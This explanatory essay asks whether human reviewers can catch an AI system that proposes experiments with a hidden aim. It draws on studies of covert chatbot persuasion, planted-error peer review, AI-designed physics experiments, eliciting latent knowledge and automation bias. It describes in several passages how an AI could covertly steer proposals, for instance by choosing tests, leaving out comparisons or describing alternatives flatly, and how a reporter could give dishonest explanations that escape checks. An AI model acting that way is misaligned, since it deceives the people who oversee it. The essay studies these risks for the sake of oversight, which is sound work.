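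Salvi and colleagues also looked at which tactics correlated with success. The strongest predictors were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Nearly all the models' pitches praised the sponsored books lavishly, so the effect of praise was hard to measure. The models chose their own tactics, so these results don't establish causation. Still, an AI justifying its proposed experiment could easily add caveats to the rejected experiments and describe them flatly, and a reviewer would probably take a flat description as a sign that the alternative was dull.

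Other studies suggest that blatant promotion is much easier to spot. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), most participants recognised advertising when a chatbot answered a question about sleep with unrequested Amazon products. People do worse when the advertisement fits the question. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested 179 people on a chatbot that worked relevant products into its answers. Even with a disclosure label, 49 per cent noticed no advertisements. People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with none.

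### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The most realistic study found much less influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 existing users among its versions. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income when natural openings arose. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36.

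People hardly noticed the bias, either. Users of the biased version rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" them than users of an unmodified chatbot rated theirs. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of the biased version would give a higher rating than a random user of the unmodified one about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The same calculation gives about 86 per cent for the openly persuasive conversation. Part of the reason is that four in ten users of the biased version never saw it mention basic income.

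Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion is hard to do well, because a chatbot that pushes more often or more forcefully is easier to detect. This is reassuring for everyday chatbot use, but it applies less well to AI-proposed experiments. The political chatbot could bring up basic income only when a suitable topic arose, and it did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. A system that proposes experiments has a chance to steer every time someone asks it for a proposal. It may not need persuasive language, because it can steer through its choice of test.

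### Errors planted in papers

Peer reviewers are a better match for a scientist reviewing an AI-proposed experiment, because they are experts whose job is to find fault with a technical document.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers, then sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30 per cent overall. Training between the papers made little difference. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, reviewers in controlled trials generally find between a quarter and a third of planted errors.

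Counting only the errors reviewers report may be unfair to them. In a letter to Times Higher Education in June 2015, a scientist who had unknowingly taken part in a *BMJ* test recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look for more. That reviewer made the right decision but was still counted as having missed the remaining errors. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who rejected a paper spotted more errors. Over 60 per cent of them noticed that the randomisation was biased, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who didn't reject it.

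This excuse wouldn't help much with a hidden aim. Planted errors make a study worse, so a reviewer who finds any three has good grounds to reject it. But a proposal with a hidden aim may be sound, with one unusual choice that has a respectable explanation. Reviewers would presumably find fewer hidden aims than errors, although nobody has compared the two directly.

People also seem to be poor at checking details against each other. An editorial quoted in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95 per cent of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

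AI reviewers find more planted errors than the *BMJ*'s reviewers did, though on different papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that its authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged that it was missing. Hidden steering also often consists of leaving something out, as with the fertiliser trial that never tested the cheaper brand. The systems reviewed the papers between March and June 2026, and newer ones may be better at catching omissions.

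The best system also made 512 comments to find its 71 errors. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were correct, and some surely were, since the original papers had faults too. But a scientist who received about 50 comments on every proposal would soon stop reading them carefully. Adding more AI reviewers may also help less than the combined total of 93 suggests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

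### Experts reading AI-written proposals

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language processing to look for concealed plagiarism in AI-written research proposals. They told the experts to assume that plagiarism was present and to search for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents, made up of 36 new proposals on topics they knew well and 14 published examples. In 12 of the 50 (24 per cent), they identified substantial copying that the original authors then confirmed. Including cases in which the original authors couldn't be reached raises the figure to 36 per cent.

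In an earlier study, experts who had no reason to suspect plagiarism rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found confirmed plagiarism in two of the four AI proposals that study published as examples. Reviewers' findings evidently depend a great deal on what they are asked to look for.

Plagiarism is easier to prove than a hidden aim, however, because a reviewer can compare the copy with its source, while a hidden aim has no such document to check against. The study also doesn't show how often experts miss plagiarism, or how often they would find similar overlaps in proposals written by people.

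Two other results concern finished research rather than proposals. In Miao and colleagues' study, experts approved most of the reports written by agents with opposing beliefs. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors with AI assistance were little better than chance at distinguishing deliberately corrupted research from honest research.

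### What a suspicion is worth

Even a reviewer who does better than chance will mostly raise false alarms if hidden aims are rare. The following numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that reviewers read 10,000 proposals and 1 per cent have a hidden aim. The reviewers flag half of the proposals that have one, and 30 per cent of those that don't:

true flags = 100 × 0.5 = 50

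false flags = 9,900 × 0.3 = 2,970

share of flags that are true = 50 / (50 + 2,970) ≈ 1.7 per cent

A flag raises the probability that a proposal has a hidden aim from 1 per cent to 1.7 per cent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.7 per cent. A flag alone is therefore a poor reason to reject a proposal and a worse reason to accuse anyone. Rejecting every flagged proposal would turn away about 59 honest ones for each one with a hidden aim, and would still let through half of the proposals that have one.

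A flag can still justify a quick follow-up, such as asking why the system left out an obvious comparison. If each follow-up takes ten minutes, reviewers would spend about ten hours for every flagged proposal that has a hidden aim. That may be worthwhile for an experiment that could do serious harm, but not for a test of wood glue. This also assumes that the follow-up lets reviewers distinguish proposals with a hidden aim from those without one, which no study has established.

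Reducing false alarms improves matters far more than catching more hidden aims:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50 | 2,970 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 30% | 100 | 2,970 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 50 | 990 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |

With a hit rate of 50 per cent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent for a flag to be as likely right as wrong. Adding a second reviewer helps only a little. If the second reviewer has the same rates as the first and makes independent mistakes, 2.7 per cent of the proposals that both flag will have a hidden aim, and both will flag only 25 of the 100 proposals that have one.

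The calculation treats each proposal separately, but a system with a hidden aim may pursue it in many proposals. Suppose one system has a hidden aim in all of its proposals and another has none. With the same invented rates, reviewers would flag about 50 of every 100 proposals from the first system and 30 from the second. If the reviewers' mistakes were independent, a system without a hidden aim would receive 50 or more flags in only about one of every 45,000 sets of 100 proposals. The mistakes might not be independent, because a reviewer who dislikes a system's writing style could flag it repeatedly. Even so, laboratories have good reason to record suspicions that are too weak to act on.

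### The study nobody has done

The obvious test would have the same AI system write two sets of proposals for experiments on harmless topics. For one set, it would propose the most informative experiments it could. For the other, it would also have a secret aim, such as making one supplier's product look good. Scientists from the relevant field would then review a mixture of the two.

Researchers would first have to check that the hidden aim had changed the proposals, because sometimes the best experiment would also serve the aim, and then a reviewer would have nothing to find. Independent experts could check this by comparing each proposal with the available alternatives before the study began.

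The honest proposals would need ordinary flaws, such as missing comparisons and overenthusiastic rationales. Otherwise reviewers could score well by flagging anything imperfect, and the study would greatly underestimate the false-alarm rate. Some reviewers should be told that hidden aims may be present while others review as usual, because Gupta and Pruthi's results suggest that this could make a large difference. Labelling some of the AI's proposals as human work would help show whether reviewers fail to notice hidden aims or defer to a machine.

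Studies should also measure separately whether people notice a hidden aim and whether they go along with it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with ordinary chatbot users in which 10 of an assistant's 28 turns contained scripted manipulation. The researchers recorded which turns people flagged and, separately, whether people chose what the assistant was pushing. A study of scientists should also ask them to name the suspected aim, because a reviewer can flag the right proposal for the wrong reason.

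A basic version could be fairly small. It would need roughly 93 independent judgements of each kind of proposal to have the usual 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a hit rate of 50 per cent from a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent. It would need more if each scientist judged several proposals, and many more to test whether reviewers do better when they see a whole series of proposals or have access to the system's logs.

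The hardest part of a study would be making hidden aims realistically rare. If half the proposals had a hidden aim, reviewers would probably become more suspicious than they are at work. If only 1 per cent did, researchers would need about 9,300 proposals to get 93 with one. A sensible compromise might be to add a few test proposals to those a laboratory normally reviews, over many months, with the laboratory's consent and a rule that no one runs them.

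## What can be checked when the reasoning is beyond the reviewer?

A reviewer has to know what a normal proposal looks like to notice something odd in one. This is harder when the AI system has information that the reviewer lacks. Some checks still work in that case, but they don't cover every question the reviewer needs to ask.

Suppose an AI system suggests that a bakery try an unfamiliar enzyme to keep its bread soft for longer. The baker, who knows no enzyme chemistry, might ask four questions:

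- Will it work? The baker can treat a few loaves and squeeze them on the third day.
- Is it safe to run? A loaf that stays soft could still cause an allergic reaction, so squeezing it won't answer this.
- Why did the system choose it? There may be ten cheaper enzymes that the proposal doesn't mention.
- What else would follow from the result? The untreated loaves in the trial would show how quickly the bakery's ordinary bread goes stale, which a competitor might like to know.

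The baker can test whether the enzyme works without learning any chemistry. Answering the other questions takes some knowledge of enzymes, the alternatives or the bakery's rivals. But a reviewer has to decide whether to allow a trial before it happens, and so needs a substitute, such as a computer simulation. Physicists have some of the best simulations, and for about ten years they have used them to test software-designed experiments that people didn't at first understand.

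### A three-kilometre ring

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects ripples in space-time by bouncing laser light along two four-kilometre arms arranged in an L. A passing ripple changes the length of an arm by less than the width of a proton. After LIGO's first detection in 2015, Rana Adhikari, a Caltech physicist who had helped refine the instrument, wanted to know whether a different layout would work better. His team used design software that the physicist Mario Krenn had originally written.

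In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari describes the first designs as "really not comprehensible by people". They were too complicated and had no symmetry. The team found ways to tidy them up but was still baffled. Adhikari would have called the idea ridiculous if a student had suggested it.

The team took months to understand the design. The software had added a three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the detector, where the light circulated before leaving. The team concluded that the ring probably used a theory for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive all along if its builders had known about the idea.

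The technical account is *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023), published in *Physical Review X* in 2025. Their software, Urania, starts with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters and adjusts their properties to improve a score. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so Urania can change the layout by adjusting these properties alone. It repeats this from thousands of starting points and removes parts that make no difference.

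After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, Urania found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a next-generation design by human experts. Before the comparison, Krenn and colleagues tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each task, so the gains came from better layouts.

One of the designs they explain in detail has a three-kilometre cavity that filters the outgoing light. Quantum fluctuations in the light push the mirrors about, which adds noise to the signal. The cavity adjusts the light so that very little of this noise reaches the measurement.

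### Why simulation could confirm the performance first

Urania scored each design with Finesse, an established program for simulating interferometers. Finesse alternately stretches and shortens the two arms, as a gravitational wave would, and calculates how much signal and how much noise reach the output. The ratio of noise to signal gives the detector's sensitivity, which Urania calculated at 100 frequencies.

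None of this requires knowing why a layout is good. Physicists understand how light behaves in mirrors and beam splitters well enough to simulate a bizarre arrangement as reliably as a familiar one. The team could therefore be fairly confident that a design would perform well months before they could explain how it worked.

That confidence extends only to what the simulation includes. When Krenn and colleagues used fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced useless designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly the frequencies tested. After simplifying their best designs, they found that those with short cavities would have far too much thermal noise, which they had not included in the original score. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and ran the optimisation again.

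Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page from Adhikari's research group, lists effects that the simulations still omit, including vibration in the mirrors' suspensions and noise from the controls that keep the mirrors aligned. Including these effects might change which layouts are best. Some beam splitters would also have to match the design to within about 0.1 per cent. The simulations are good evidence that the ideas work, but they don't show that anyone could build and operate the detectors.

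### What the simulation left open

Krenn and colleagues penalised designs that sent too much laser power through the optics or into the light sensors, because that would damage them. Urania avoided these two hazards because the penalties affected its score. It would not have avoided a hazard that nobody had thought to include in the score or the design limits, even one obvious to a technician.

The reason Urania chose a design is unusually easy to find, because it scores designs with a written formula. The formula rewards sensitivity in a chosen range of frequencies and penalises excess power. It contains nothing about who makes the mirrors, so a reviewer who reads it can rule out a preference for one supplier without understanding any of the 50 designs. A language model that proposes an experiment has no such formula. It supplies a rationale, which may not describe what determined the choice.

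An odd choice is also weak evidence of a hidden objective, because AI agents may often make odd choices for no particular reason. *TheoPhysEval*, discussed below, reports that agents asked for new research problems often dwelt on details that people would find uninteresting.

Urania simplifies designs by changing one part at a time and checking whether performance suffers. A reviewer with a good simulation could do the same to a proposal to find parts that don't help answer the stated question. In the glue trial described earlier, removing the second supplier would not make the answer about drying time any worse, so the reviewer would know to ask what the second supplier was for.

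Reviewers who don't understand a design will have the most trouble judging what else would follow from a result. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, adopt a definition by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, under which scientists understand something if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise "without performing exact calculations". A simulation can calculate any consequence a reviewer asks about, but only someone who understands the design is likely to think of the right ones.

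Once Krenn's team understood how one of their programs had produced an unusual quantum state, they could immediately apply the trick to other problems. Before that, they could have confirmed that the setup worked, but not said what else it made possible. Not knowing this was harmless in quantum optics, but a dual-use review in biology is meant to identify what else a result makes possible.

### Correct designs that looked wrong

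Krenn built that program, MELVIN, to combine lasers, crystals and other standard parts into experiments on entangled photons (particles of light whose measurements are linked even when they are far apart). In Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, Krenn recalls studying its printouts in early 2016 and finding one that made no sense. "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist," Krenn thought.

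MELVIN had two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. Krenn expected that combining them would give at most nine dimensions, but one design produced far more entanglement. Krenn eventually realised that MELVIN had put the crystals inside an interferometer, which made them equivalent to a larger number of crystals. The underlying technique dated from the early 1990s. Other teams have since carried out experiments that MELVIN found.

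After 2021, a newer program proposed a way to entangle two particles that had never interacted, using a design that looked nothing like the standard one from 1993. According to Quanta Magazine, Krenn was again convinced that it must be wrong. The team confirmed the design with a separate mathematical analysis, and in December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment, which worked.

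Krenn's suspicion was reasonable both times. Urania's designs for a handful of frequencies also looked too good to be true, and turned out to be. A surprising design can be a discovery or a software fault, and a reviewer can't tell which from how surprising it is. The separate analysis was useful because it didn't depend on the program that produced the design.

Experts can also reject correct work in their own speciality. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems contributed by theoretical physicists. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49, but the graders initially marked several of these correct answers wrong. When they checked with the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and the agent was right in every such case.

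Those experts had chosen the problems and worked out the answers themselves. A reviewer reading an unfamiliar proposal knows much less about the problem, so would probably reject good work more often.

The agents made mistakes too. Without internet access, GPT-6 Astra wrongly dismissed two problems as impossible. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a relevant published paper instead of the different data given in the problem. A specialist who knew the paper might easily have missed the error.

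Chandra and colleagues accepted only problems with a checkable answer, so when an agent and an expert disagreed, someone could redo the calculation. Reviewers have no calculation to redo when the disagreement is about why a system preferred one experiment to another.

### Why biology is harder

Krenn and colleagues say that a search like Urania's needs a clear score, a huge number of possible designs and a reliable, reasonably fast simulator. Biology has plenty of possible designs, but most experiments on living things have no simulator comparable to Finesse.

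Bengio and colleagues explain why in their 2025 plan for a Scientist AI. The equations of quantum physics apply to every molecule, but solving them for anything other than small systems takes too much computing power. Chemists therefore use approximations that need less computation but apply more narrowly. Cells are too large even for those, so biologists use concepts that predict more general properties rather than the behaviour of every molecule.

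Some parts of biology have good predictors, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2024. But a reviewer can't work out everything a protein will do in an animal from its shape. The Australian team behind the deadlier mouse virus discovered the danger only by doing the experiment.

A detector design is simulated before it is built, and a mistake mostly costs money. For a modified virus, the experiment may be the only way to learn whether the design works, and running it may create the hazard the reviewer was worried about. Reviewers can sometimes test a harmless part first, for example by making one protein in a cell extract, but this doesn't show what the part would do in a whole organism.

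### A system that explains what people want to hear

The AI system could explain its reasoning to the reviewer, but it would have to be trained to explain honestly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes why this is difficult. Latent knowledge here means what a system has worked out but doesn't report.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One component predicts what the security camera will show after each possible action. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still showed the diamond in place. To predict that picture correctly, the component must take the tampering into account, so information about the theft is somewhere inside it.

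The developers add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases in which people know the answer, and hope that it will also be honest in cases that people can't follow. There are two ways for a reporter to do well in this training:

- A direct translator puts what the system has worked out into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that.

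The two give the same answers whenever people can see what happened, so training on those cases can't separate them. They differ only when the camera footage misleads everyone, which is when an honest answer matters most.

Mistakes by the people who provide the answers make this problem worse. If they get 20 of 1,000 training questions wrong, a perfect direct translator would match 980 of their answers and a perfect human simulator would match all 1,000, so training would favour the simulator. The uncorrected solutions in *TheoPhysEval* would have had this effect on any model trained to match them.

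A reviewer of an AI-proposed experiment could face the same problem. If the baker asks whether the enzyme is safe for people with allergies, a human simulator would give the answer a baker would reach from the proposal. Its explanation would sound convincing because it would be the baker's own reasoning.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses trying to favour the direct translator by rewarding reporters whose answers are more varied and harder to predict. A dishonest reporter could get around this by picking at random among the stories that fit what people can see, so specific, varied explanations do not guarantee honesty.

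Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee that the system is honest, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest system and one that predicts the evaluators' verdicts can behave identically throughout training, so the feedback gives no reason to prefer either.

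The theorem doesn't establish how often training would produce the dishonest system, or rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings. But Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems, including the Scientist AI.

Some evidence from current models is more encouraging. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many of a model's responses about the same case to infer what the model believed. For the best models, a single stated probability captured over 90 per cent of the inferred belief's predictive value. Stated probabilities were much less informative for weak models. However, the method would miss anything that never affected a model's responses.

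*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test for whether a model uses information that it doesn't report. Researchers ask the model for a probability and, separately, have it choose an action in the same situation. If its actions help predict the truth even after the researchers account for its stated probability, the model must have used unreported information. For example, a system might rate two suppliers as equally likely to have the purer hardener, yet nearly always order from the one that does. This test works only if someone eventually finds out the truth, so a reviewer would need records of many earlier proposals with known outcomes.

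### Explanations that a reviewer can question

The Scientist AI separates facts from records of what people said, partly to avoid this problem. If an enzyme supplier claims in a brochure that a product is safe, the Scientist AI would treat the supplier's wish to sell it as one possible explanation for the claim, and whether the product is safe as a separate question.

This should make the system less likely to repeat what people say or want to hear. It doesn't fully answer Friedl and colleagues, because the system still has to learn what "safe" means in cases nobody can check. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that the meaning of such statements must be determined by the broader pattern of evidence, since the wording alone isn't enough. They describe what the data-preparation software must achieve, but not a finished way to achieve it.

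The system would also give explanations that people can question. An Explainer proposes statements relevant to the answer, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. The user sees a summary and can ask what justifies any part of it, then what justifies that justification, and so on. The baker could ask why the enzyme should survive the oven, and then what the evidence is for the temperature at which it breaks down.

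Nobody could follow every branch of a long explanation. If each statement rests on three others, the fifth level down has 3⁵, or 243, statements. The probabilities that the system assigns to statements would help the reviewer decide where to look, because a statement rated 60 per cent likely deserves more attention than one rated 99 per cent. But this assumes that the system reports those probabilities honestly.

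The probabilities also allow a check that takes no knowledge of the subject. For any event X, and any set of possibilities z of which exactly one is true:

P(X) = sum over all z of P(z) × P(X | z)

Suppose the system says that the treated bread is 80 per cent likely to stay soft. Asked for details, it says that the flour is 50 per cent likely to contain the right kind of starch, and that the bread is 90 per cent likely to stay soft if it does and 30 per cent likely if it doesn't. Those figures imply:

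0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60 per cent

The baker doesn't need to know chemistry to see that 80 and 60 can't both be right. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that a system that breaks this rule gives answers that depend on how someone divides the question. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, since a human simulator could also give consistent answers.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit in their 2025 plan. They expect the system's intuitive answer to a question to often be more precise than its explanation, and say that this answer "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but predicts how a real stream will move using intuition they can't explain. They hope that users could get increasingly detailed explanations, but don't promise that these would ever account for the whole answer.

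The best way to check an explanation is to test what it predicts. Krenn and colleagues explained one detector design by saying that light pressure moves very light mirrors, which greatly amplifies the signal. If that explanation is right, the amplification should disappear when the mirrors are too heavy to move. When they set the mirrors' masses to infinity in the simulation, the signal became about a thousand times weaker. This result is much better evidence than a persuasive account, and it would be equally good if an AI system had supplied the explanation.

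Even a correct explanation of how an experiment works may not show why the system chose it. For example, the rationale for the lenient safety assay described earlier is accurate about how the assay works.

### Refusing, waiting or relying on others

A reviewer could refuse any proposal they can't understand. This rule is simple and protects against every kind of problem, but it would have ruled out MELVIN's design and the three-kilometre ring. Refusal makes more sense when a mistake could be irreversible, as with a modified virus, because the possible harm then outweighs the loss of one idea.

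Waiting until a team understands a design avoids discarding the idea, and a team that works out why the design succeeds can often use the trick elsewhere. But Krenn and Champion say that it usually takes weeks to understand a computer-designed experiment. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, reports that many of the tricks in the 50 detector designs are still "completely alien" to the researchers. If one person had spent a week understanding each of GPT-5's 29,527 reaction mixtures at Ginkgo, the job would have taken about 570 years.

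Better tools could shorten the time it takes to understand a design. Klimesch and Krenn argue in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that new tools will be essential for understanding unconventional detector designs. Another approach is to ask for simpler designs. Theseus, which Krenn developed after MELVIN, represents each quantum experiment as a network and removes every connection it can without spoiling the result. Scientific American reports that Krenn's team could understand Theseus's designs almost immediately, whereas MELVIN's had taken days or weeks.

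Simplifying a design can reduce its performance. Krenn and colleagues gave up half the sensitivity of one of Urania's detectors to get a simpler version. That may be a reasonable trade for a reviewer, especially if the simpler design leaves less room for parts that serve an unstated purpose. But finding out which parts of an experiment can be removed is much harder without a simulator.

Reviewers can also rely on other experts, if they can find the right ones. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and in some areas one specialist might not manage all the problems in a single category. A proposal that combines several fields would need several reviewers, who might each approve their own part without anyone understanding the whole.

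Reviewers can rely on a program like Finesse, which does a calculation that other people have tested and can repeat. They can also ask a second AI system to judge the proposal. That system can be quick and knowledgeable, but the reviewer then has to decide whether to believe its explanation as well. Where possible, it is better to ask the second system for a calculation or test that someone can check than for its opinion.

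How long to wait and whom to trust in the meantime depend on what could go wrong. A laboratory could reasonably try an optical design on the strength of a good simulation and work out the theory later. If no expert understood a biological design, a cautious panel would hold the experiment back until someone had tested a harmless part of it. That would delay some good research, and the panel would have to accept that many of the delayed experiments were safe.

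## Do reviewers approve too readily when a machine makes the proposal?

A reviewer who can't check everything has to take part of a proposal on trust. People often trust machines more than they should, even when they have years of training and can see the information they need to correct the machine. The size of the effect varies widely. In one trial, pathologists adopted about a tenth of an AI system's mistakes. In another experiment, the least experienced radiologists misclassified four out of five mammograms when the advice was wrong. Nobody seems to have measured the effect in scientists who approve AI-written experiments.

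### Acting on bad advice and missing what nobody flagged

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and to discount, or not look for, evidence against it. It leads to what *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes as errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. For example, letting a spell-checker "correct" an unusual surname is an error of commission, and overlooking "form" where you meant "from" because nothing is underlined is an error of omission.

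A reviewer might likewise approve a doubtful experiment because the system ranked it first, or overlook a hazard because the proposal's safety section doesn't mention it. Errors of omission are the bigger worry for hidden steering and unstated questions, since a proposal never mentions either. Most of the recent trials test how people respond to wrong advice, so they provide more evidence about errors of commission.

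The idea that people approve a machine's proposals too readily comes from aviation. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published experiments in which students did a simplified cockpit task on a computer, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events it failed to announce. They also followed its advice when it was wrong, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

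In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that the bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites an influential explanation: people have limited attention and give less of it to tasks a machine seems to be handling. If this is right, a conscientious but busy reviewer could be as vulnerable as a lazy one.

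### When it is reasonable to trust the machine

Suppose an AI system makes the right decision 95 times out of 100, and a reviewer working alone makes it 80 times. If the reviewer always agrees with the system, they will make five mistakes instead of 20, but they will catch none of the system's mistakes. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove bias, which here means accepting mistakes the reviewer could have caught with what they knew or could easily have found out.

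Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, distinguished good reliance on AI from bad. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI system's answers with sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians who were initially wrong switched to the system's answer 64 per cent of the time when it was right, and those who were initially right kept their answer 65 per cent of the time when the system was wrong.

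Chanda and colleagues call this discriminating reliance rather than blind deference. That seems fair, because physicians who deferred blindly would hardly ever have kept their own answers when the system disagreed. But these physicians still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which the system contradicted it.

When a machine has a good record, its rare bad proposals are harder for reviewers to catch, partly because checking starts to feel pointless. If a reviewer sees five proposals a week and one in 100 is bad, a bad one arrives about every 20 weeks on average. If one in 1,000 is bad, the average wait is nearly four years, and the reviewer's checks find nothing in the meantime.

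A run of good proposals also proves less than it seems to. Even if 3 per cent of a system's proposals were bad, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of getting 100 good ones in a row:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

This assumes somebody would have recognised a bad proposal. In practice, people mostly learn whether an experiment worked, so the fertiliser trial described earlier would have counted as a success. Successful experiments are a good reason to trust the system's technique, but not its choice of question.

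### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors could see the original recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had put serious mistakes into three of the six recommendations. Roughly 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

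The doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, scores in each were about 28 points lower. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the gap includes both the harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice.

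*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. So health professionals can do worse with wrong advice than with no advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

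| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. These rates may not apply to ordinary practice, because the researchers invented the suggestions and a real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases might not stay in use for long.

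Other trials found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed samples with and without AI assistance. They adopted a harmful wrong answer in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 per cent. But the AI system was wrong in only 120 of them, so the pathologists accepted 10 per cent of its mistakes. The 0.2 per cent figure measures how much harm this system did, while the 10 per cent figure is a better guide to what might happen with a less accurate one.

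*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) has a similar problem with its denominator. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent) they dropped a correct judgement because of wrong advice. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so wrong advice must have misled the experts more than 7 per cent of the time. They corrected a wrong judgement only 29 times, so the advice they acted on did slightly more harm than good.

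People can also trust machines too little. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly on its own. The doctors would apparently have done better if they had deferred to it more. Krenn made the same kind of mistake when he disbelieved MELVIN's correct design, so reviewers who were tougher on every AI proposal would reject some good experiments.

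### Approving an agent's requests

Outside medicine, some of the best figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so a perfectly careful user might approve even more. But 62 per cent of users have at some point either turned the permission checks off or told the software not to ask again about a type of command.

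To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent once a tester had seen 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so the danger was usually visible in the text.

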